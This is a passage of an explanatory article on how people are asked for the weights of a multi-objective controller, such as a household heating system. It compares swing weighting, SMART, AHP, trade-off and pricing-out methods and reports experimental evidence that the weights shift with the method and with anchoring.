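# Setting the weights of a multi-objective controller: why one person gives different weights under different methods, and how to combine several people's weights

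## What is a weight in a weighted objective, and how are people asked for one?

A multi-objective controller is an automatic decision rule that chooses actions to serve several aims at once. A heating system has to keep a house warm, keep the air fresh and keep the bill down. Planning software for a heavy lorry trades safety against journey time and energy, and a public body may score the bids for a contract by a formula with a dozen criteria. The aims conflict, so the designer must decide how much of one the controller should give up to get more of another. Usually the designer gives each aim a number, called its weight, and has the controller maximise the weighted total.

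Those numbers express what somebody wants, so they can't be measured from the house or the lorry, and a designer who would rather not guess has to ask people. Most methods for asking come from decision analysis, the applied form of decision theory, which developed in the 1960s and 1970s around human choices such as where to build or which house to buy.

### The weighted sum and its scales

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house with one heating controller, whose objectives are cost, comfort and air quality. Before anyone can discuss weights, each objective needs a range, from the worst level to the best level that its scores will cover. The monthly bill ranges from €120 at worst to €60 at best. Comfort is measured as the hours a week in which occupied rooms are colder than 20 °C or hotter than 26 °C, and ranges from 20 hours to none. Air quality is measured as the average carbon dioxide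 concentration, and ranges from 1,400 parts per million to 600. A scaled score expresses each level as a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The scale here is linear, so a bill of €90 scores 0.5.

A policy is a complete way for the controller to behave. If policy x reaches level x_i on objective i, its overall value is

V(x) = Σ w_i v_i(x_i), with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1,

where v_i is the scaled score and w_i the weight. The list of weights is the weight vector.

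The household fixed its ranges before anyone drew up a policy. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), calls a scale set this way a global scale. A local scale takes its end points from the best and worst options being compared, so it changes whenever somebody adds or removes an extreme option.

### A weight is the value of a swing

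If two policies differ only in the bill, €120 under one and €60 under the other, the terms for the other objectives cancel and the difference in V is w_cost × (1 − 0) = w_cost. So the weight on cost is the value of moving the bill from its worst level to its best, on a scale where moving all three objectives from worst to best is worth 1. Decision analysts call a move from worst to best a swing.

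A weight is narrower than what most people mean by importance. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would still turn down a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more and is worse in every other way. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls questions of the form "how important is this criterion relative to that one?" meaningless, although people answer them readily. Nobody can say whether money matters more than lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The Government Analysis Function describes the resulting mistake, in which people give safety a huge weight because of its name even though the best and worst options are almost equally safe.

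Building research has similar figures. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality scored 9 out of 10 as a factor in comfort and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. A designer would be wrong to copy these scores into a controller as weights, because they do not show how many parts per million of carbon dioxide are worth one degree. And if Ana's boiler could move the bill only between €85 and €95, her weight on cost should be much smaller, however she feels about money. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the rule that, other things equal, an attribute's weight should increase with its range.

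### When adding up is legitimate

A weighted sum requires mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off a person accepts between any two objectives must not depend on the level of a third. Smith and Dyer (2021) note in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more objectives, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. Two objectives require a different condition. Suppose Ana would pay €30 a month for warm rooms when the air is fresh, but only €5 when it is stale, because then she opens the windows and the heat escapes. Her trade-off between cost and comfort depends on air quality, so no weight vector reproduces her preferences. To detect such dependence, the Government Analysis Function suggests listening for people who say "it depends" when an analyst asks them to compare two objectives.

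Merging objectives sometimes repairs the model. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a nearby park and a nearby swimming pool, but cares much less about the pool if there is already a park. Replacing the two with a single criterion, facilities for exercise, removes the problem. According to Pöyhönen, the condition often fails in practice, and most analysts never check it.

Even where the condition holds, the scaled scores can be wrong. Analysts usually draw each v_i separately, by asking which level lies halfway in value between worst and best. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a stretch of life as its quality, times the square root of its length, times a function of consumption. Her preferences are independent in the required sense, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked for the halfway point between quality 0.2 and quality 1.0, she will naturally say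 0.6, but the additive formula requires 0.447. Using 0.6 gives a weighted sum that can rank her options wrongly. Analysts can safely ask about each objective separately only if they assume two further conditions, difference independence and difference consistency. Roughly, how large an improvement on one objective feels must not depend on the levels of the others, and it must agree with what the person would choose.

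### Weights inside controllers

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, the weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it in the same form as above, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fixing the weights makes the problem an ordinary one with a single reward. Designers who do not yet know the weights can train for many sets of weights at once, as *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does for lorries, with weights on safety, time and energy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends a single policy when the user's preferences are fully known and stable, and otherwise a set that contains an optimal policy for every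 possible weight vector, from which someone still has to choose.

Machine learning papers are often less precise than decision analysts about what a weight means. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the weight as the importance of each objective, the wording Morton objects to.

Heating controllers show why the scales matter. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is

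r = −ω λ_E (heating and cooling power) − (1 − ω) λ_T (degrees outside 20–26 °C, summed over eight zones).

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the constants λ_E and λ_T bring power and degrees to comparable size. These constants serve the same purpose as the ranges, so ω = 0.5 is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know their values. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark that covers thousands of simulated environments, describes performance as highly sensitive to the weights, which it says are often tuned by hand. A single set of weights could not express the same trade-off in every environment until the benchmark's designers put both terms on a common scale.

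The same weight can also produce different behaviour in different software. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Building Control* (2026) compares learning controllers with a predictive controller, which plans a day ahead and minimises an objective. At low weights on discomfort, not heating at all gave the lowest value of the objective. The predictive controller began to heat at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.107, and the learning controllers began at lower weights.

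Weights may hardly matter when the objectives do not compete. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated a California office whose default reward puts 0.2 on comfort, 0.4 on energy cost and 0.4 on carbon. When they cut the comfort weight to 0.05 and raised the energy weight to 0.55, the daily cost stayed within 0.7% of the default's $37.18. All those runs shared the same biased starting data, which kept their results similar. But in mild July weather the lowest available settings also kept the occupied rooms comfortable, so there was little conflict between the objectives anyway.

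### Asking for numbers

Suppose Ana's answers under every elicitation method agree with weights of 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for comfort and 0.1 for air quality. Real people's answers vary with the method, but the arithmetic of each method is easiest to follow with a consistent respondent.

In direct rating, a person gives each objective a score, typically from 0 to 100. If she gives scores of 90, 45 and 15, the analyst divides each by the total of 150 to get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In point allocation, she divides 100 points among the objectives, here 60, 30 and 10. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, point out that she must also keep track of how many points remain, and they cite evidence that this makes answers less repeatable.

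In SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, Ana ranks the objectives, gives the lowest one 10 points and rates the others upwards from there, with no upper limit. She gives air quality 10, comfort 30 and cost 60, and dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, defended simple ratings of this sort because busy officials could learn them quickly. He thought that people answered questions about hypothetical options unreliably, and became so bored that they accepted whatever the sequence of questions suggested. His critics mainly complained that the original SMART left the ranges out of the question. A later version, SMARTS, included them, and another, SMARTER, used only the ranking. The usual conversion for three ranked objectives gives every respondent the same weights, 0.61,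 0.28 and 0.11.

Swing weighting asks about the change in each objective from its worst level to its best, called a swing, and starts with the swing the person values most. The analyst asks Ana to imagine everything at its worst level: a €120 bill, 20 uncomfortable hours a week and 1,400 parts per million. He then asks which one she would move to its best level first. She picks the bill, which gets 100 points, and rates the other swings against it, giving 50 to comfort and 17 to air quality. Dividing by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Morton explains the method with a fairy godmother who grants a house buyer one wish at a time. The buyer values £100,000 off the price at 1.00, a move from the outer zone to the centre at 0.85, 200 more square feet at 0.50 and "character" at 0.30. Normalised, those are 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

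### Asking for a point of indifference

The trade-off method avoids ratings of weight altogether. A value trade-off, in the definition of *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs* (2002), is how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another, and the analyst finds it by adjusting an option. Ana compares a €60 bill with 20 uncomfortable hours against a €120 bill with none, air quality being equal. She prefers the cheap, cold option. The analyst raises its bill step by step until she no longer cares which she gets. Say that happens at €90. Then

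w_cost × v(€90) + w_comfort × 0 = w_cost × 0 + w_comfort × 1,

and since v(€90) = 0.5, comfort weighs half as much as cost. A comparison of cost with air quality reaches indifference at €110, where v is one sixth. Together with the rule that weights sum to 1, the two equations give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For n objectives, the method needs at least n − 1 such answers, each harder to give than a rating. The weights also depend on the scaled scores in a way that swing weights do not. If €90 really scored 0.7 for Ana, the same answer would make comfort weigh 0.7 times as much as cost. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) adds that the objective must vary continuously, which is awkward for something like job security.

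Pricing out measures each objective in money. The analyst asks Ana how much she would pay each month for the full swing in comfort, and how much for the full swing in air quality. She says €30 and €10. The full swing in the bill is worth €60, so the weights for the bill, comfort and air quality are in the ratio 60 : 30 : 10. Cost-benefit analysts ask samples of citizens a similar question about willingness to pay when a public benefit has no market price.

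### Asking for comparisons in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised, Ana takes two objectives at a time and states which is more important and by how much. She answers in words, which stand for numbers: 1 for equal, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme importance, with the even numbers in between. With n objectives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If she puts cost over comfort at 2, comfort over air quality at 3 and cost over air quality at 6, the answers and their reciprocals fill a square matrix A:

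| | Cost | Comfort | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Comfort | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Air quality | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of A, the vector w of positive numbers, scaled to sum to 1, for which Aw is a multiple of w. Saaty explains in *How to Make a Decision* that if every entry of A is exactly a ratio of weights, w_i/w_j, then Aw = nw, where n is the number of weights, so the eigenvector recovers the weights. Here Aw = 3w for w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). When the answers are inconsistent, the multiple, called the eigenvalue, exceeds n, and MathWorld's *Analytic Hierarchy Process* gives that excess as the measure of inconsistency. The standard question doesn't include ranges, although Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested versions that show them.

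The best-worst method, described in *Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026), needs fewer comparisons than AHP. Ana first names her most important objective, cost, and her least important, air quality. She then rates, on the same scale of 1 to 9, how much more important cost is than each other objective, and how much more important each other objective is than air quality. For n objectives this takes 2n − 3 comparisons, so eight objectives need 13, compared with 28 in AHP. A computer then searches for the weights that minimise the largest gap between any ratio she stated and the corresponding ratio of weights.

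The two procedures agree when the answers are consistent. If Ana says 9 instead of 6 for cost over air quality and keeps her other two answers, they are no longer consistent, because 2 × 3 does not equal 9. The eigenvector is then (0.639, 0.279, 0.081), while the best-worst calculation gives (0.657, 0.266, 0.077). The difference is small, but it comes from the calculations rather than from psychology, since both use the same answers.

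### Inferring weights from choices

An analyst can also infer Ana's weights without mentioning weights to her. The analyst shows her pairs of whole policies, records which she picks, and searches for the weight vector that best accounts for her choices. A common model sets the probability that she picks A over B to 1/(1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)])), where V is a policy's value and β sets how strongly her choices depend on the difference in value. Under this model, she almost always picks a policy with a much higher value and chooses almost at random between policies with nearly equal values. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes this kind of fit, a logistic regression on a dataset of human preferences, to weight the principles in a language model's reward.

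Control engineers also use this approach. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) fits a predictive controller's cost function to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) fits weights to corrections. A person or an automatic check marks which way a plan should change, and the algorithm looks for weights that agree with those corrections. Respondents don't have to judge swings under either method, but the analyst has to trust the assumed formula, because the fit will return weights whether or not the person trades objectives off by adding them up.

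### Three people and four policies

Ben's weight vector is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and Chloe's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The installer offers four policies: E saves energy, K keeps the rooms warm, V ventilates hard, and M is a middle course. The table gives each policy's scaled scores and its weighted sum for each person.

| Policy | Cost | Comfort | Air quality | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
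| E | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| K | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.445 | 0.69 | 0.395 |
| V | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ana's figure for E, for instance, is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.67. Her ranking is E, M, K, V, while Ben's is K, M, V, E and Chloe's is V, M, K, E. Each has a different favourite, and all three rank M second.

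The installer now has two problems. First, if he questions Ana again by another method, he will probably get a different weight vector, which could change her best policy. If her weight on cost fell below about 0.44, with comfort and air quality still weighted three to one, her best policy would switch from E to K. Second, even if all three members of the household answered with perfect consistency, he would have three weight vectors for a controller that accepts only one.

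## How much do one person's weights differ from method to method?

To find out whether Ana's weights would change with the method, an experimenter has to question one person about the same decision several times, with a different method each time. Researchers have run such experiments since the early 1980s, mostly with students. On average, some pairs of methods give nearly the same weights and others give very different ones. A difference in weights doesn't always change which option comes out best.

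### How far apart are two weight vectors?

Experimenters often report the correlation between the weights a person gives under two methods. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show how this can mislead with the vectors (0.03, 0.27, 0.70) and (0.31, 0.33, 0.36), whose correlation is 1. Someone who gives the first vector cares mostly about one objective, while someone who gives the second hardly distinguishes between the three. Correlation misses this difference because it measures whether two sets of weights rise and fall together, but not how much the weights vary within each set.

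Suppose Ana gave both sets of weights, each with the largest weight on cost and the smallest on air quality. Under the steep weights, policy E, which saves energy, scores 0.76 and ranks first by a wide margin. Under the flat weights, E scores 0.46 and ranks third, while M, the middle course, ranks first with 0.50.

Other measures do pick up the difference. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights is the share of weight that has moved between objectives, here 0.34. Ratios also show the difference, since cost weighs 23 times as much as air quality in the steep vector and 1.2 times as much in the flat one, a disagreement by a factor of about 20. Krivulin, Prinkov and Gladkikh (2022), in *Using pairwise comparisons to determine consumer preferences in hotel selection*, use the largest disagreement of this kind, on a logarithmic scale, to judge how well a weight vector fits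 a person's pairwise comparisons. Ratios also work when people weight different numbers of objectives. Adding objectives lowers the average weight, because the weights must sum to 1, but it need not change the ratio between any two existing weights.

A designer may care only whether the best option changes with the method. That depends on the options as much as on the weights, so a rate of agreement from one experiment doesn't apply to a different set of options.

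### College applicants and nuclear waste sites

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, had 70 people evaluate hypothetical college applicants. Each applicant had two scores from the SAT (an American admissions test), a school grade average, and a measure of extracurricular activities. The experimenters obtained each participant's weights by four methods: the trade-off method, AHP, point allocation, and a statistical fit to the participant's overall judgements of 10 or 15 applicants. They added a fifth set that weighted all four attributes equally. They then tested how well each set predicted the participant's direct comparisons of 20 pairs of applicants.

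The weights differed systematically between methods. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that direct weights were the least spread out and AHP weights the most. Yet on average all the methods predicted the 20 comparisons about equally well, except equal weighting, which did clearly worse.

Different weights can predict the same choices because a pair of options changes order only if their scores are close. Ana's weights put E ahead of V, the policy that ventilates hard, by 0.42. If her weight on cost fell from 0.6 to 0.5, with the rest still split three to one between comfort and air quality, E would still lead V by 0.30. But the same change would reverse the order of M and K, the policy that keeps the rooms warm, because they were only 0.055 apart. A test of mostly clear-cut pairs will therefore make the methods look interchangeable. Two methods with the same average accuracy may also get different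 pairs right.

The participants also rated the methods, and they tended to have less trust in those they found more difficult. This is a disadvantage for the trade-off method, because its questions are harder.

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight the objectives in a harder decision, the choice of a site for a nuclear waste repository in the United States. The participants were students at the University of Southern California, according to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). They used swing weighting, the trade-off method, pricing out and a ratio method similar to SMART. The experimenters judged the methods by three standards, and no method was best on all three.

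The trade-off method did worst on internal consistency, which meant that a person's rankings agreed with her numbers within one method. Convergence meant that different methods gave the same weights. The ratio method and swing weighting agreed most closely, while the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method. Pricing out did best on external validity, which the experimenters tested by comparing the students' weights with weights they had obtained from managers at the Department of Energy.

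Pricing out, the method that disagreed with all the others, came closest to the experts. This isn't strong evidence that it measures preferences better, because students may want something different from what the managers of a waste programme want. But it weakens the common inference that two methods must be right because they agree. Ratio and swing questions both ask for ratings on a scale of points, so people may bring the same habits to both. The experimenters recommended combining the trade-off method with pricing out and having an analyst present to help people notice and correct their inconsistencies.

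### Five methods and a choice of jobs

In both experiments, the researchers chose the attributes that everyone weighted, whereas Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen let participants choose their own. Their Internet experiment, reported in 1997 and published in a journal in 2001, had 407 participants, most of them students whose teachers had assigned the task. Each participant named three jobs or careers that were realistic for them, picked two to five attributes such as salary or job security, and rated the jobs on each. The range for each attribute ran from the worst of the three jobs on that attribute to the best.

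Everyone then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and AHP, in random order. Each person saw one of four versions of the AHP questions. The versions used either the standard numbers from 1 to 9 or an alternative set called the balanced scale, and either showed the attributes' ranges or left them out.

The table gives average ratios between weights. Where it shows a span, the averages come from separate groups of participants.

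| Method | Most important to second most important | Largest to smallest, three attributes | Largest to smallest, five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1.31–1.62 | 3.08 | 3.93 |
| Swing weighting | 1.23–1.45 | 2.75 | 3.54 |
| Trade-off | 1.36–1.56 | 2.82 | 4.78 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 | 5.45 | 6.19 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 | 3.51–3.60 | 5.61–6.46 |
| AHP, 1-to-9 scale | 3.76–3.93 | 6.04–6.19 | 7.08–7.38 |

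With only two objectives, a ratio of 3.8 means weights of 0.79 and 0.21, while a ratio of 1.4 means 0.58 and 0.42. A controller using the AHP weights would nearly always favour the leading objective, while one using the other weights would often compromise.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no reliable difference between the weights people gave under direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method. In the earlier experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than direct or swing questions did, but Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen could not reproduce that result. Their design may have made the weights more similar, because people used all five methods in one sitting of about half an hour. The researchers suspect that many people reused their earlier numbers for direct rating.

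For 69% of participants, the same job came first under all five methods, and for 56% all three jobs came in the same order. Any two of the four methods other than AHP gave the same top job for 80 to 86% of people. The 1-to-9 version of AHP gave the same top job as each of those four for 75 to 82% of people, and the balanced version did so for 82 to 89%.

The researchers also calculated SMARTER weights from each person's ranking alone. These picked the same top job as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or the trade-off method for 76 to 78% of people. Most of the agreement between methods therefore seems to come from the ranking, with the numbers adding only a little. With three jobs to choose from, one will often be better on nearly everything the person cares about, and then almost any weights will select it. Differences in weights would be more likely to change the choice of a controller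 that can choose among hundreds of policies, many of them close in value.

At the end, participants saw the scores their jobs had received under each method, without the methods' names, and rated how well the scores reflected their opinions. The methods' average ratings ranged from 2.41 to 2.76 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). People had no clear favourite, so the researchers could learn little from the ratings about which weights were right.

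### Round numbers and verbal labels

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute most of the differences to respondents choosing from a small set of convenient numbers, which differs from method to method. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, compared with 44% in SMART. Hardly anyone went above 100 points in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, although the rules allowed both.

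The habit of spacing scores evenly is enough to produce different weights from the same opinion. Suppose Ana ranks cost first, comfort second and air quality third, and always scores them ten points apart. In SMART she starts at the bottom and gives air quality 10, comfort 20 and cost 30, so her weights for cost, comfort and air quality are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. In swing weighting she starts at the top and gives cost 100, comfort 90 and air quality 80, so the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The two weight vectors correlate perfectly but lead to different policies, E and M.

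Round numbers also explain why the spread of weights grew with the number of attributes. Someone with two attributes might give them 100 and 80, a ratio of 1.25. If she adds a third and gives it 50, the ratio of largest to smallest rises to 2, although her view of the first two has not changed. In the data, the ratio between the top two attributes stayed the same however many attributes people had. The researchers suggest that people may be using numbers mainly to rank the attributes.

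AHP offers a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the numbers behind the words without changing the words. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, proposed the balanced scale because steps on the standard scale change the weights by unequal amounts. With two objectives, moving from 1 to 2 on the standard scale raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. The balanced scale uses numbers that make every step add 0.05 to the larger weight.

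The next table lists the five labelled steps, the weight each would give the preferred of two objectives, and how often participants in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment used each step. The remaining answers used the unlabelled steps in between.

| Label | Standard number | Weight | Share of answers | Balanced number | Weight | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally important | 1 | 0.50 | 7% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6% |
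| Slightly more | 3 | 0.75 | 19% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Strongly more | 5 | 0.83 | 22% | 2.33 | 0.70 | 18% |
| Very strongly more | 7 | 0.88 | 13% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 19% |
| Extremely more | 9 | 0.90 | 6% | 9.00 | 0.90 | 7% |

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that each label was about equally common under both scales, which suggests that people chose a word and paid little attention to its number. If people had started with a ratio and looked for the matching number, they would have chosen much stronger words on the balanced scale. Answers did shift somewhat, with the top four of the nine steps, counting unlabelled ones, receiving 30% of answers on the standard scale and 45% on the balanced one. This shift was far too small to keep the ratios the same, since 86% of answers on the standard scale made one attribute at least three times as important as another, compared with only 45% on the balanced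 scale.

This means that whoever designs the scale partly decides how extreme the weights will be. There is some evidence for the balanced scale. Participants' comparisons were more consistent when they used it, and an earlier paper, *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements* (Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo, 1997), had found its results more accurate than those of the standard scale. However, its steps are even only when there are two objectives. BPMSG's *Why the AHP Balanced Scale is not balanced* gives an example with seven objectives, one of which is "strongly more important" than the rest. The standard scale gives that objective 45% of the weight, the balanced scale gives it 28%, and a version of the balanced scale corrected for the number of objectives gives it 37%.

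Direct rating and point allocation differ in a similar way, although they look like variants of one method. Doyle (1999), in *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, found that direct ratings fall in nearly equal steps from the most to the least important item, whereas point allocations, which must add up to a fixed total, drop steeply at first and then level off. He attributes this curve to the fixed total, and found it again in problems such as dividing a budget, where the total is part of the task.

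Preferences can't be the whole cause of such patterns, because numerical methods also distort judgements of physical facts. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgments*, asked people to judge the lengths of lines in bar charts, where the right answer is known. Individuals were more accurate with direct rating than with point allocation. Correcting for direct rating's known bias improved its accuracy further, but the same correction did not help with point allocation.

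A rival explanation is that the methods measure different things. Scholz, Dorner and colleagues, in *A configuration-based recommender system for supporting e-commerce decisions*, draw on earlier work that separates three meanings of importance: how easily an attribute comes to mind, how much a person cares about it in general, and how much the available differences in it affect a particular choice. Only the last is the kind of weight used in a weighted sum. A direct question that leaves out the ranges may well measure one of the others. But this can't explain much of the AHP result, because the AHP weights were about equally extreme whether or not the questions showed the ranges.

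### Asking the same question twice

People also give different answers when they repeat the same method. An experimenter must know how much those answers vary to tell how much of a difference between two methods is due to the methods.

Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, had people give weights on two occasions and applied both sets to simulated options. The two sets selected the same option 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% of the time with point allocation. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, compared direct rating with two methods that have a fixed starting point. People arrived at the same option 91% of the time with the method resembling swing weighting, 87% with direct rating, and 75% with the method resembling SMART.

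In the job experiment, direct rating and swing weighting gave the same top job for 86% of people, about as often as direct rating does when repeated. The comparison is loose because the people and options differed and the job-seekers answered everything in one session. Still, ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain that much disagreement. The gap between AHP and the other methods needs another explanation. Random error raises some people's ratios and lowers others', so it is very unlikely to more than double the average in groups of over 90 people.

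Repeat answers can be much less stable than the simulated choices suggest. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked 220 people in Germany for swing weights on nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain, loneliness and mobility, and asked again two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times. For five of the nine aspects, individuals' two weights agreed poorly by the usual statistical standard. The researchers had excluded people who gave several illogical answers, so the true agreement is probably lower.

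The same people answered more consistently when given a simple choice. When asked whether the worst possible state of health was better or worse than being dead, 83% gave the same answer both times. The group's averages also barely changed. A health problem lowered the value of a person's health state by an average of 0.08 in both surveys, and the averages for particular problems differed by only 0.004 between surveys.

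van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, found a similar contrast between methods. Their 60 Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for deciding which medical treatments a health system should pay for. Each used a five-point rating scale and one other technique. When the researchers averaged each group's weights first and then compared the techniques, the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.97. Within individuals the average correlations were only 0.43 to 0.66, and a typical criterion moved six to eight places in a person's ranking.

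Nobody in that study repeated a method, so part of the difference between methods may be noise. Rating 14 criteria on a five-step scale also forces many ties, which makes the ranks unstable. People who had already used another technique also gave more equal weights in point allocation, ranking and pairwise comparison, perhaps because they stayed close to their earlier answers. Averaging several people's weights removes errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves any bias they share, such as the one the AHP scale introduces.

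Some studies have measured variation both within a method and between methods. Sayles, Smith and Jeffrey (2020), in *Customer priorities for water and wastewater services*, compared three methods and found that customers' rankings varied little within a method but significantly between some of the methods. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, questioned stakeholders in a Swiss wastewater system using swing weighting and a variant that combines it with SMART. The two methods gave significantly different weights, and the weights changed over time under both, though less under plain swing weighting.

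### When the decision changes

Despite those changes, one of the six wastewater systems, an unconventional decentralised design, came first or second in 92% of the Swiss surveys and interviews. Zheng and Lienert (2018), in *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, later interviewed ten stakeholders twice about a similar decision with 19 objectives. In one round they asked for weights, and in the other they inferred them from choices between hypothetical systems. The best options were again similar, even though some individuals' preferences looked rather different between interviews.

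In *Does choice of multicriteria method matter?* (Hobbs, Chankong and colleagues, 1992), water planners at the US Army Corps of Engineers screened plans for urban water supply by several methods, including direct rating, trade-offs and AHP. The results depended at least as much on the method as on the planner. Weights from direct rating, the most common method in practice, were also likely to misstate the trade-offs that planners were willing to make. These were experienced professionals working on realistic problems, so the effect isn't limited to students. No method had majority support, and many of the planners would have preferred no formal method.

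If the method affects the weights as much as the person does, the installer should at least use the same method with everyone in the household, as van Til and colleagues advise for comparing individuals. Suppose he used AHP with Ana and swing weighting with Ben, and Ana's weights were far more lopsided. He might conclude that she was more stubborn, even though two people with identical preferences could have produced the same two sets of weights.

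## How do starting points, ranges and groupings shift the weights?

Even if the installer uses the same method with everyone in the household, he still has to choose a reference objective, decide how wide to make each range, and either list comfort as one objective or divide it into parts. None of these decisions changes what Ana wants, but experiments suggest that each can change the weights she gives. For ranges, theory gives exactly how much a consistent person's weights should change.

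### Stopping short

People who estimate a number often start from one they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes the classic demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people about the share of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

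The same thing can happen in the trade-off method, where the analyst starts one objective at its worst level and improves it until the person is indifferent. Someone who adjusts too little will name too small an improvement. The effect on the weights depends on which objective the analyst improves.

Suppose Ana's true weights are 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for comfort and 0.1 for air quality, and she names an improvement a fifth smaller than it should be. The analyst first uses cost, her most important objective, as the reference. He asks how far the bill must fall from €120 for the saving to be worth as much as removing all 20 uncomfortable hours. Her true weights imply a fall to €90, but she says €96. This makes comfort's weight too low, at 0.4 times the weight of cost instead of 0.5 times.

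Next he uses air quality, her least important objective, as the reference, and asks what reduction in uncomfortable hours would be worth as much to her as the full swing in air quality. The right answer is 6.7 hours, but she stops at 5.3. This makes comfort seem 3.75 times as important as air quality instead of 3 times, so its weight comes out too high. If she compares cost with air quality accurately, her weights are (0.64, 0.26, 0.11) with cost as the reference and (0.56, 0.35, 0.09) with air quality as the reference.

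### Looking for an apartment

In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this prediction on 336 people from six European countries. Participants considered hypothetical apartments that varied in monthly rent (€1,500 to €600), commute (15 to 5 km) and distance to a shopping centre (500 to 100 metres). The researchers kept the last range narrow so that most people would rank shopping distance low. Rent came first for 85% of participants, but the analysis used each person's own ranking.

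Everyone answered three trade-off questions, one for each pair of objectives. Both versions of the method use the comparison between the most and the least important objective, so the versions differ in only one answer. The table gives the average weights.

| Reference | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important objective | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important objective | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
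| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

As predicted, the middle objective got less weight when the most important one was the reference, and the other two got more. The average shift was modest, but some people's weights shifted much more. In the most extreme case, the middle objective's weight differed by 0.655 between the two versions.

Participant 64 is a milder case. This person ranked rent first, the commute second and the shops third, and gave three answers:

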